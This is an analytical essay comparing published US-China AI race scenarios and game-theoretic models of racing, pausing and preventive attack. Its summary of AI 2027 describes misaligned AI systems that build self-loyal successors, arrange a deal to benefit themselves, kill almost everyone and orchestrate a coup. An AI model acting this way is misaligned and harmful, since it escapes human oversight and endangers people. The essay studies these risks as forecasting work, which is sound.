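# What decides whether AI race scenarios end in war, a deal or dominance

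## How do published AI race scenarios end, and what do they assume?

An AI race scenario describes how a contest between states to build the most capable artificial intelligence might unfold. The contestants are nearly always the United States and China. Think tanks and independent researchers have published such scenarios since 2023, some as stories with dates and invented companies, others as sets of possible futures that a government could plan for. Some end in war between the two powers, others end in a deal or with one power dominating the world, and in several the AI systems escape human control.

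Two levels of AI capability recur in these scenarios. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay from the research organisation RAND, describes human-level or better cognition across a wide variety of tasks. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) sets a much higher bar, describing AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human level to superintelligence, and it could be short if AI systems take over AI research. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

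The scenarios have four kinds of ending. War means armed conflict between the powers, and a deal means an agreed limit or division. Dominance means that one state can impose its will on the rest. Loss of control means that AI systems, rather than any state, decide what happens. Dominance rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lasting superiority great enough to impose one's will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The leader is the state ahead in AI, and the trailing power is its closest rival.

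### One story with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional AI race month by month. Millions of people have read it, according to Rodriguez and Cox on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in 2026, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. China merges its AI laboratories into one national effort and steals an OpenBrain model early in 2027. By March OpenBrain has an AI that surpasses the best human programmers, and by September it has Agent-4, which surpasses any human at AI research. Agent-4 is misaligned, and researchers find suggestive evidence of this. A whistleblower leaks their memo, and in October a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to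 keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. China offers large concessions for a pause, and the President refuses. Both countries arm, then sign a peace deal that their AI systems have arranged to benefit the AIs themselves. In 2030 the AI system that the deal produces kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, takes over most of its American rivals' computing power and rebuilds its AI in a form that humans can inspect. The United States and China sign a treaty in 2028. Around 2030, AI systems orchestrate a bloodless coup in China, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

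So the race branch ends in loss of control and the slowdown branch ends in dominance, although a treaty comes first in both. Neither ends in war, but the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. In the slowdown branch, in late 2027, Beijing considers fighting if it cannot get a mutual slowdown.

The two branches of *AI 2027* split at a single committee vote, but they also differ in whether alignment research succeeds. In the slowdown branch, the committee votes to slow down, and within about three months researchers build a capable AI with the aims they intended. Had that research failed, OpenBrain would have given up its lead and still had a misaligned system. The authors finished the race ending first, as the course that seemed most plausible to them, and then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They say the slowdown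 branch makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is gloomier, arguing that the race ending is the only realistic one and that the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

### Why the leader's advantage might grow by itself

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument behind stories of this sort, without characters or dates. The argument starts with AI systems doing AI research themselves. Once automation has removed the main bottlenecks in that research, every strategically important capability, including military power, depends on a single factor, which is how good a country's strongest AI is at improving AI. A better AI also makes faster improvements, so the leading country pulls further ahead.

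*AI 2027* illustrates the size of the effect. In its August 2027, OpenBrain's systems multiply the pace of algorithmic research by 25 and DeepCent's by 10. Each month at those rates, OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary progress and DeepCent makes 10, so OpenBrain's lead grows by 15 months of ordinary research. The lead may not keep growing. *AI 2027* points out that both sides will at some point meet diminishing returns. DeepCent might then close the gap, if OpenBrain has not already used its advantage.

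If no international agreement stops the race, Amadori and colleagues expect the trailing power to attack when it knows it has one last chance to avoid losing, starting a highly destructive war between major powers. It will know this if it can predict the leader's progress or if the leader fails to hide it. If the trailing power doesn't attack, the leader builds superintelligence. The leader then dominates the world permanently if it can control the superintelligence. Otherwise, humanity faces extinction or permanent disempowerment.

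A deal does not appear among these outcomes because the paper considers only what happens if international coordination fails to prevent dangerous AI. Its result therefore gives no reason to think a deal unlikely. For the case where coordination fails, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from two premises, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational actors which put survival first. These premises are usually used to argue that the United States should race, but they give a rival that accepts them the same reason to refuse to lose. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would raise the risks of great-power war and of loss of control, and would undermine liberal democracy.

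In Amadori and colleagues' account, middle powers have little influence on any of this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold parts of the AI supply chain, but the superpowers would probably build their own within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would be a poor deterrent because its red line would be unclear and it would have no smaller penalty to impose first. That leaves a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes its patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a war on the way. Even then, nothing would oblige the patron to respect its ally's sovereignty.

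If AI progress levels off before AI can decide a war between superpowers or escape human control, the argument no longer applies. Amadori and colleagues don't forecast this case in detail, but they list its risks: extreme concentration of power as automation causes mass unemployment, manipulation by persuasive AI (to which they think democracies are especially vulnerable), and new weapons, possibly including some that break mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can strike first without being destroyed in return. The weapons matter most for a race, because even without superintelligence, a state that feared for its nuclear deterrent would have a motive to strike early.

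### Scenarios built to differ

Other researchers chose their assumptions first and then wrote scenarios from them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, starts with 25 parameters and builds five scenarios around two of them: whether progress stays gradual or AI-automated research makes it fast, and whether one dominant actor or many develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. In Plateau, as published on the think tank's website, AI companies run short of good training data and then of money. Talk of an arms race fades by early 2027 because policymakers and defence analysts no longer expect AI to deliver a decisive military edge. The ending depends on a last enormous training run. If it disappoints, AI becomes an ordinary and widely shared tool. If it succeeds, the advance spreads to freely downloadable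 models, someone removes their safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

The Centre's scenario Big AI ends with a handful of firms controlling AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. This is a form of dominance, but it fits none of the four kinds of ending because the dominant party is a group of companies.

RAND has built its scenarios around who controls AI. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sketches four worlds, in which American companies, the US government, China or an international public-private consortium leads. In that paper, nationalisation by Washington could set off an arms race, as other governments start their own programmes for fear of falling behind. A later RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues), compares eight futures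 that vary in how centralised AGI development is, with titles such as Cold War 2, The New '90s and The Corked Bottle.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on American strategy that appeared on the site Kritik Bakış in February 2026, describes eight possible worlds by combining two answers to each of three questions. The first is whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or to "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which is excellent at some things, poor at others and eventually reaches a limit. The second is whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate.

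The *AI 2027* team later published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a different kind of scenario that describes what the team thinks should happen. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade of alignment work. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would scale up slowly and openly under the plan, sharing everything except their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

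| Scenario | AI progress | Lead and catching up | Who develops the best AI | Aims of the AI systems | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Superintelligence by December 2027 | China two to three months behind | One US company, one Chinese national project | Misaligned on both sides | Loss of control |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Superintelligence by April 2028 | US loses its lead, then regains it with more computing power | Merged US companies, one Chinese national project | US system aligned, Chinese system misaligned | Treaty, then US dominance |
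| *AI 2040: Plan A*, from Rodriguez and Cox | Superintelligence in 2040 | Both powers hold back under verification | Several companies in several countries | A decade of alignment work | Deal |
| Amadori and colleagues, rapid progress | AI automates AI research | Leader's advantage grows | Superpowers | Left open | Dominance, war or loss of control |
| Amadori and colleagues, plateau | Stops short of decisive capability | Not modelled | Superpower-based companies | Humans keep control | No single ending |
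| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau | Gradual | Easy to copy | Many actors | Humans keep control | Calm adoption, or a wave of cyberattacks |
| Centre for Future Generations, Big AI | Capable agents that still need oversight | China short of hardware | A few dominant firms | Humans keep control | An economy of AI agents, or firms beyond government control |
| Pavel and colleagues, four worlds of 2023 | Rapid | China leads in one world | Companies, US government, China or a consortium | Not varied | Advantage to whoever leads, or shared gains |
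| Pavel and colleagues, eight AGI futures | AGI in prospect | Differs by future | Centralised or decentralised | Differs by future | Includes Cold War 2, The New '90s, The Corked Bottle |
| Kritik Bakış, world one | Superintelligence | Hard | US and China both race | Not varied | Struggle for a lasting lead |
| Kritik Bakış, world two | Superintelligence | Hard | US races, China does not | Not varied | US alone at the frontier |
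| Kritik Bakış, world three | Superintelligence | Easy | US and China both race | Not varied | Proliferation |
| Kritik Bakış, world four | Superintelligence | Easy | China does not race | Not varied | Brief US lead |
| Kritik Bakış, world five | Bounded and jagged | Hard | US and China both race | Not varied | Long innovation race with lower stakes |

### What varies and what nobody varies

Published scenarios differ most in the pace of progress, followed by the ease of catching up and the number of developers. Their other assumptions vary much less. The United States leads in nearly every scenario. The exception is a 2023 scenario in which Pavel and colleagues imagined a Chinese breakthrough, which the experts they consulted thought highly unlikely.

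The value of winning also gets little scrutiny. *AI 2027*, Amadori and colleagues, and Katzke and Futerman all assume that superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear-armed rival. The essay on eight worlds is more careful and treats a permanent lead as an extreme case. If superintelligence would not overcome a nuclear deterrent, the trailing power could lose the race and still defend itself, which would remove its main reason for attacking the leader.

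Governments in these scenarios also tend to recognise what superintelligence means in time to act on it. This is a separate assumption, since a leader can believe in a decisive advantage that does not exist or overlook one that does. A RAND exercise suggests that such beliefs affect behaviour. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions in which participants advised the US government on its response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual processes. Participants brought their own beliefs to the game, and their advice may not match what a president would do.

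Attitudes to risk hardly vary across the scenarios. In the slowdown branch of *AI 2027*, the President's AI adviser presents a choice between a compromise with China and an all-out race that might provoke nuclear war. The President chooses the race because he thinks that China may not fight, and that a deal will still be available if it does. A more fearful president with the same information could have accepted the compromise five months before the treaty in the story.

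### Changing one assumption at a time

None of these scenarios is evidence of how probable its ending is. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to examine but less likely to come true. A plot with ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about an 11% chance of happening in full. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, accepts this trade-off in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that vague claims are more likely to be true but that working through events in detail produces specific hypotheses. His team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Even so, 2027 was only the team's single most likely year for AGI at publication, and its median dates were later. An update in July 2025 moved its median forecast for superhuman programming another year and a half later.

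Counting endings is also a poor guide to the odds, because authors choose them for contrast. The Centre for Future Generations says it picked its scenarios partly for diversity. The forecasting record of *AI 2027*'s authors deserves some weight. In a 2021 scenario, one of them correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though much else in it was wrong. But that record covers technology and policy, and nobody has a record of predicting how great powers behave close to superintelligence.

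Scenarios are more useful for finding out what an ending depends on. A reader can change one assumption, keep the others, and see whether the ending changes. In Amadori and colleagues' race, if the leader conceals its programme completely while progress stays hard to predict, the trailing power never learns that its last chance to attack has come. That rules out a deliberate attack and leaves dominance and loss of control as the possible endings. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, if Agent-4 had the aims its developers intended, the committee would vote the same way and the President would still refuse to negotiate, but the United States would hold a superintelligence that obeyed it. The likely ending would then be American dominance, unless Beijing attacked first.

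The eight worlds can be compared one assumption at a time because neighbouring worlds differ in only one. World one has superintelligence, breakthroughs that are hard to copy and a China that is racing. Washington might have only a short time to stop others from reaching superintelligence, and a pact of mutual restraint would be fragile. World three differs only in that breakthroughs are easy to copy, so each side soon has whatever the other builds. Preventing proliferation to rogue states and non-state groups becomes urgent for both powers, and a US–Chinese deal is more viable, according to the essay, though still hard to enforce. World five differs from world one only in that AI progress is bounded, which makes the race a grinding contest over innovation with lower stakes. These comparisons rest on an essayist's judgements about plausible behaviour, not on a model or data, but they show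 in which direction each assumption shifts the outcome.

Changing one assumption can change another. China's decision to race depends partly on how Beijing judges the pace of AI progress and the difficulty of catching up. According to the essay, China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first. World two, in which China does not race, might therefore last only until the American breakthrough it describes.

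Other assumptions matter only in pairs. For example, a trailing power might be unable to see the leader's programme and also doubt that superintelligence would be decisive. If it could see the programme perfectly but still had that doubt, it would not be alarmed. If it lost the doubt but still could not see the programme, it would be afraid but would not know when to act. It would have a reason to attack and know when to do so only if both assumptions changed, so testing either one alone would make that assumption seem harmless.

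## What do formal models say the ending turns on?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game-theoretic model of the AI race gives each state a few options and puts a value on every result. The modeller then looks for stable outcomes, in which neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. The modeller can also change one assumption about the race and work out exactly what follows. Where two models disagree, a reader can trace the disagreement to a particular assumption. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so, like the scenarios, they show what an ending depends on but not how likely it is.

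### Race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not had peer review, describe two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already shown competitors cutting safety to win. The newer model allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race. It has four main quantities:

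- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in developing superintelligence. Zero means parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to lose the race safely than to win it. At 0 there is no difference, and at 1 the winner takes all.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe win. At C = 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as the win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how far luck rather than the capability gap settles who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins.

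A state that pauses and still wins gets a safe superintelligence, while one that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability s = 0.85, leaving a 15% risk of ruin for both sides. But racing also makes a state faster by B = (1 − s)/σ. When both sides make the same choice, the leader's base chance of winning is P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), and the trailing power's is 1 − P.

Each state then has two thresholds. Writing P for its own base chance of winning, it pauses beside a pausing rival if

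C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and it pauses against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Both thresholds rise with W, because a bigger prize justifies a bigger risk. They also rise with 1 − P, the state's base chance of losing, because a state that expects to lose has more to gain from cutting corners.

Comparing C with these thresholds gives four possible worlds. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so each state will pause only if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the trailing power races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, mutual pausing is the only stable outcome.

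Suppose, for illustration, that Δ = 0.1, W = 1, C = 2 and σ = 0.1. The leader then has a 73% base chance of winning. Its thresholds for C are 0.39 and 4.31, so at C = 2 it pauses if its rival pauses and races if its rival races. The trailing power's thresholds are 2.79 and 13.42, so it races whatever the leader does. The leader therefore races too, and the result is Preemption.

Both states do worse if they both race than if they both pause. On the model's scale, where a safe win is worth 1, the leader can expect 0.32 and the trailing power −0.07 if both race, compared with 0.73 and 0.27 if both pause. The pause fails because the trailing power could get 0.34 by racing while the leader pauses. That would raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62%, which outweighs the added risk of catastrophe.

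Changing one value at a time gives these results:

| Change from the example | Leader's thresholds (rival pauses; rival races) | Trailing power's thresholds | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (C = 2) | 0.39; 4.31 | 2.79; 13.42 | Preemption |
| Δ = 0 | 1.59; 8.86 | 1.59; 8.86 | Trust |
| Δ = 0.2 | −0.38; 1.35 | 3.56; 16.38 | Subversion |
| W = 0.7 | −0.02; 2.71 | 1.65; 9.10 | Trust |
| W = 0.5 | −0.30; 1.65 | 0.89; 6.21 | Safe Harmony |
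| σ = 0.2 | 0.33; 1.39 | 1.19; 2.94 | Safe Harmony |
| C = 3 | 0.39; 4.31 | 2.79; 13.42 | Trust |
| C = 5 | 0.39; 4.31 | 2.79; 13.42 | Safe Harmony |

In all three Safe Harmony cases, the trailing power would still race if the leader did. Both pause because the leader pauses whatever the trailing power does, and the trailing power then prefers to pause too.

From this starting point, each of the four quantities can change the outcome by itself. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, Preemption lasts until C reaches 3.10 at a capability gap of about 0.13, but only until C reaches 1.59 at exact parity. This differs from their statement that Preemption dominates near parity, where the temptation to sprint is greatest. With C = 2, Preemption covers gaps from roughly 0.03 to 0.17, where the trailing power is desperate and the leader still insecure. At smaller gaps, the trailing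 power has a good enough chance in a safe contest that it doesn't exploit a pause. At larger gaps, the leader is far enough ahead to pause without fear.

Doubling σ takes the example all the way to Safe Harmony, partly because the sprint adds less speed (B falls from 1.5 to 0.75). The example also becomes Trust if the risk of racing is 30% rather than 15%. Roussel and colleagues support their 15% with surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as severe as permanently losing control, which leaves a wide range of reasonable values.

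In this model, a pause makes superintelligence safe, but it falls short of a deal because one state still gets there first. With W = 1, Safe Harmony therefore ends in dominance. In the case with C = 5, the trailing power still has a 73% chance of being the one dominated. The model determines whether the two states risk loss of control, but it barely covers how they would share power afterwards.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control, C, has risen since 2023, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, the AI risk declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and new government AI safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but none gives a value for C, and a government can sign a declaration while continuing to race. Two of the seven authors work with the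 Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) seems to contradict this conclusion. In its model, the size of the disaster does not affect when a state deploys AGI.

The model compares deploying first with letting a rival do so. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and the AI is aligned with probability π. If it is misaligned, both states suffer a disaster of size D. The state that deploys second receives a share S of the prize. The payoffs are:

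First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state therefore prefers to deploy first once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. Deployment has a positive expected value only above a higher threshold, [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had.

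With I = 1, π = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 10, a state deploys once the prize is worth 2, although deployment is worthwhile only above 12. Doubling D to 20 leaves the first threshold at 2 but raises the second to 22, so a worse disaster enlarges the suicide region without delaying deployment. For the same reason, Tan expects that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that people survive, would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

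The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In Tan's model, a rival will deploy anyway, and its AI is just as likely to be misaligned, so a state that holds back avoids no risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses makes catastrophe less likely, and if both pause the risk is zero. If their states instead faced the same 15% risk whatever they chose, C would cancel out there too, and both states would race for any W above zero.

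The assumption can also be relaxed in the other direction, so that if a state holds back, its rival deploys with probability q, and nothing happens if the rival doesn't deploy. With S = 0, Tan's threshold becomes [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D]/π, so the size of the disaster, D, affects the threshold whenever restraint has some chance of preventing the disaster. In the example with D = 10, the threshold is 2 when the rival is certain to deploy, 3 when q is 0.9 and 7 when q is 0.5.

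Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is a given. That fits the last weeks before deployment better than the years in which governments can still influence each other's plans. The two results could both be right about different stages of the same race. Fear of losing control would then favour a deal early on but stop having that effect near the end.

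Tan's result also depends on each state trusting its rival's AI as much as its own. If a state thinks its own AI is more likely to be aligned, D returns to the threshold for deploying and lowers it, because deploying first now looks like a way to prevent the disaster. In the earlier example, a state that gives its own system a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's 45% deploys once the prize is worth 1 instead of 2. If D is 20, it deploys even for a prize worth nothing. Both states can believe that their own AI is more likely to be aligned, though at most one can be right.

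The two models agree about the winner's advantage. A larger S in Tan's model has the same effect as a smaller W in the other, and as S approaches one half, the threshold for deployment rises without limit. In the example, guaranteeing the second state a share of about 45% would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states together. Tan also proposes making the deploying side forfeit a large deposit if it skips an independent safety check. The ideal deposit is twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could post, and there would be no one to collect it in a race between great powers.

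### Two models from RAND

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. The outcome depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone, is greater than c.

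If the gain from accelerating alone is greater than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. If the gain is smaller than the cost, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 produces a coordination game. If acceleration helped less, so that x were 0.4, the gain would fall to 0.8, and a cost of 1 would be enough to produce a coordination game.

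This model falls between the other two on the value of restraint. A country that holds back avoids c if its rival does too. If the rival accelerates, the country incurs c whether or not it holds back, so c cancels out, as in Tan's model, and the country won't slow down alone however great the danger. Subversion and Safe Harmony therefore cannot arise. By contrast, the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model may pause alone because it could still win, and would then do so safely.

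Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if those returns favour it strongly enough. In the example with c = 1, mutual restraint must earn 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1 more if the chance is 50%. So restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. It is also doubtful that restraint would earn more at all, since a country that develops AI faster would normally get useful products sooner.

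This model represents war only through c, which includes the danger that instability between great powers escalates to conflict. Neither country can choose to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include hostile acts. In its simplest game, the United States and China would get the highest economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding AGI-enabled "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the competition more unstable.

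Repetition makes matters worse in Root's model too, but it can help in Abraham and colleagues' model. The two RAND models give more similar results on shared danger. In Root's final version, the accumulated risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

### When a state would rather attack

Besides racing or pausing, a trailing power can attack the leader's programme. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should usually be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why rational states may still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain.

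Preventive war results from a commitment problem. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues more generally that bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift so far and so fast that the rising state cannot offer enough now to make up for what its rival stands to lose later. A rapid AI takeoff could be an extreme shift of this kind.

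A simplified version of this reasoning gives a condition for attack. Let r be the chance that the leader will come to dominate if nobody stops it, and L the trailing power's loss if that happens. Waiting then has an expected cost of r × L. Let f be the chance that an attack works, and K the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attacker pays K for certain and still faces the original danger if the attack fails, so its expected cost is K + (1 − f) × r × L. Attacking is the cheaper choice if

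f × r × L > K.

A moderate change in the estimate of either r or f is enough to switch the outcome between war and peace. With L = 1, K = 0.3, r = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the left side is 0.40 and the state attacks. If r falls to 0.5, the left side is 0.25, and if f falls to 0.3 instead, it is 0.24. The state doesn't attack in either case.

K is probably the hardest of the four to estimate, because it includes the risk of nuclear war. If leaders regard nuclear war as three times as bad as being dominated, a 10% chance of it accounts for all of K = 0.3, and a 14% chance raises K to 0.42 and reverses the decision. No government could estimate the risk precisely enough to distinguish a 10% chance from a 14% chance.

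The condition leaves out bargaining, which is central to Fearon's and Powell's accounts. If the leader can offer something that the trailing power receives only if it does not attack, the value of that offer adds to K. In the first example, any concession worth more than 0.10 would prevent the attack, provided the trailing power trusted the leader to deliver it. The condition also assumes that the trailing power must attack now or never, and that a failed attack leaves the leader's prospects unchanged.

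Adding the option of attack to the race models changes two of their results. In the Safe Harmony case with C = 5, mutual pausing is stable and nobody risks a catastrophe, but the trailing power still has a 73% chance of ending up dominated. With r = 0.73, f = 0.5, L = 1 and K = 0.3, the left side of the inequality is about 0.37, so the trailing power would attack a leader that was pausing.

Fear of uncontrolled AI favours restraint in the model of Roussel and colleagues, but a state that fears a catastrophe from a rival's AI also has one more reason to destroy it. An r of 0.5 is too low to justify an attack by itself, but a 20% chance that the leader causes a catastrophe twice as bad as being dominated raises the expected harm of waiting from 0.5 to 0.9. The left side then rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and the state attacks.

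All of these are estimates in the minds of leaders, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that for deterrence, what decision-makers believe about the approach of AGI and its consequences matters more than the facts. He groups the ways of averting an attack into three strategies, which correspond to the terms of the condition:

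- Hardening or hiding AI facilities lowers f.
- Threatening retaliation raises K. This works poorly against covert sabotage or cyberattack, because the victim may not know whom to punish.
- Reassurance, for example through transparency or shared technology, lowers r or L.

Mueller also notes that the leader, having already developed AGI, might launch a preventive attack on its rivals to keep them from catching up.

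### Does the case for racing also justify attacking the racer?

The attack condition can be used to test Katzke and Futerman's argument that believing superintelligence would be decisive gives both powers the same reason to refuse to lose. An American government that races because it fears Chinese dominance assigns high values to r and L. If Beijing believes the same about American superintelligence, its r and L are just as high, and it has a motive to stop the American programme by force.

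But an attack requires more than a motive. With r = 0.8, L = 1 and K = 0.3, it must also have a better than 37.5% chance of working, and believing that superintelligence is decisive does not raise that chance.

Fearon, in his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, disputes their premise of a decisive military advantage. He argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. A state that lost the race would then keep its deterrent, and L would be much smaller. At L = 0.5, the left side of the first example falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and the attack no longer makes sense. Fearon concludes that the prospect of decisive AGI weapons justifies neither an intensive arms race nor a preemptive attack. Katzke and Futerman grant the premise for the sake of argument and Fearon rejects it, but on both views the case for racing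 and the case for attacking depend on it. Leaders who wrongly believe in a decisive advantage would still have a motive to attack.

The other premise, that states are rational and put survival first, supports the argument less than it appears to. Such a state would fear both domination and nuclear retaliation, which raises K along with L. People can live under foreign domination, and a government might even stay in office as a subordinate. A state that cared only about survival would therefore risk nuclear war to avoid domination only if it expected domination to destroy it.

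Katzke and Futerman also describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would choose restraint if each could rely on the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The formal models support this description only if the winner gains a decisive advantage and losing control would be very harmful. A decisive advantage means W = 1, and in the example from Roussel and colleagues' model, the two states then reach Trust only if C, the harm from losing control, is above 2.79. At lower values, the trailing power would race even against a rival it trusted completely.

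The risk of war could help deter racing. In the Preemption example, the trailing power gains only 0.07 by breaking a mutual pause. If racing also brought a risk of attack that lowered the racer's expected payoff by 0.08, the trailing power would no longer gain by breaking the pause, and Preemption would become Trust. Models that leave out attack may therefore make restraint look harder than it is. The threat has this effect only if pausing removes it, because a leader that expects an attack whether it races or pauses has no reason to pause.

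## Would superintelligence give its first owner a decisive advantage?

The case for racing and the case for attacking the racer both depend on the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive. The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". Ten years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake in the race for it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes both passages and lists the belief that superintelligence would be decisive as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing.

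Writers use "decisive advantage" to mean at least three different things. The weakest is military superiority, the ability to win a conventional war. A commentary from LawAI argues that the first country with AGI might immediately be able to defeat every other country in battle, although nuclear arsenals could still deter it from trying. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, uses a stricter definition, under which a state has a decisive advantage if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage in return. The most demanding definition is lasting dominance, the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026) use this definition in *Demonstrating Restraint*, taking it from forthcoming work by Coates.

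### From superiority to dominance

North Korea shows how little superiority can achieve against a nuclear state. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, point out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but little ability to make it do anything it strongly opposes. Fearon explains why in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a conflict between major powers. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. AI-driven economic growth or a better army would therefore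 give the leader little extra leverage over a nuclear rival when the rival's vital interests are at stake.

A leader that could disarm its rival would escape the auction but might still not dominate it. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, and US leaders didn't use the monopoly to disarm or subdue it, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike. A disarmed rival could also rebuild. Fearon expects a cyberattack on nuclear forces to disable them only for a time, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the rival's government.

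The usual argument for a decisive advantage nevertheless goes through disarmament. It has four premises:

- Superintelligence makes weapons research much faster and cheaper.
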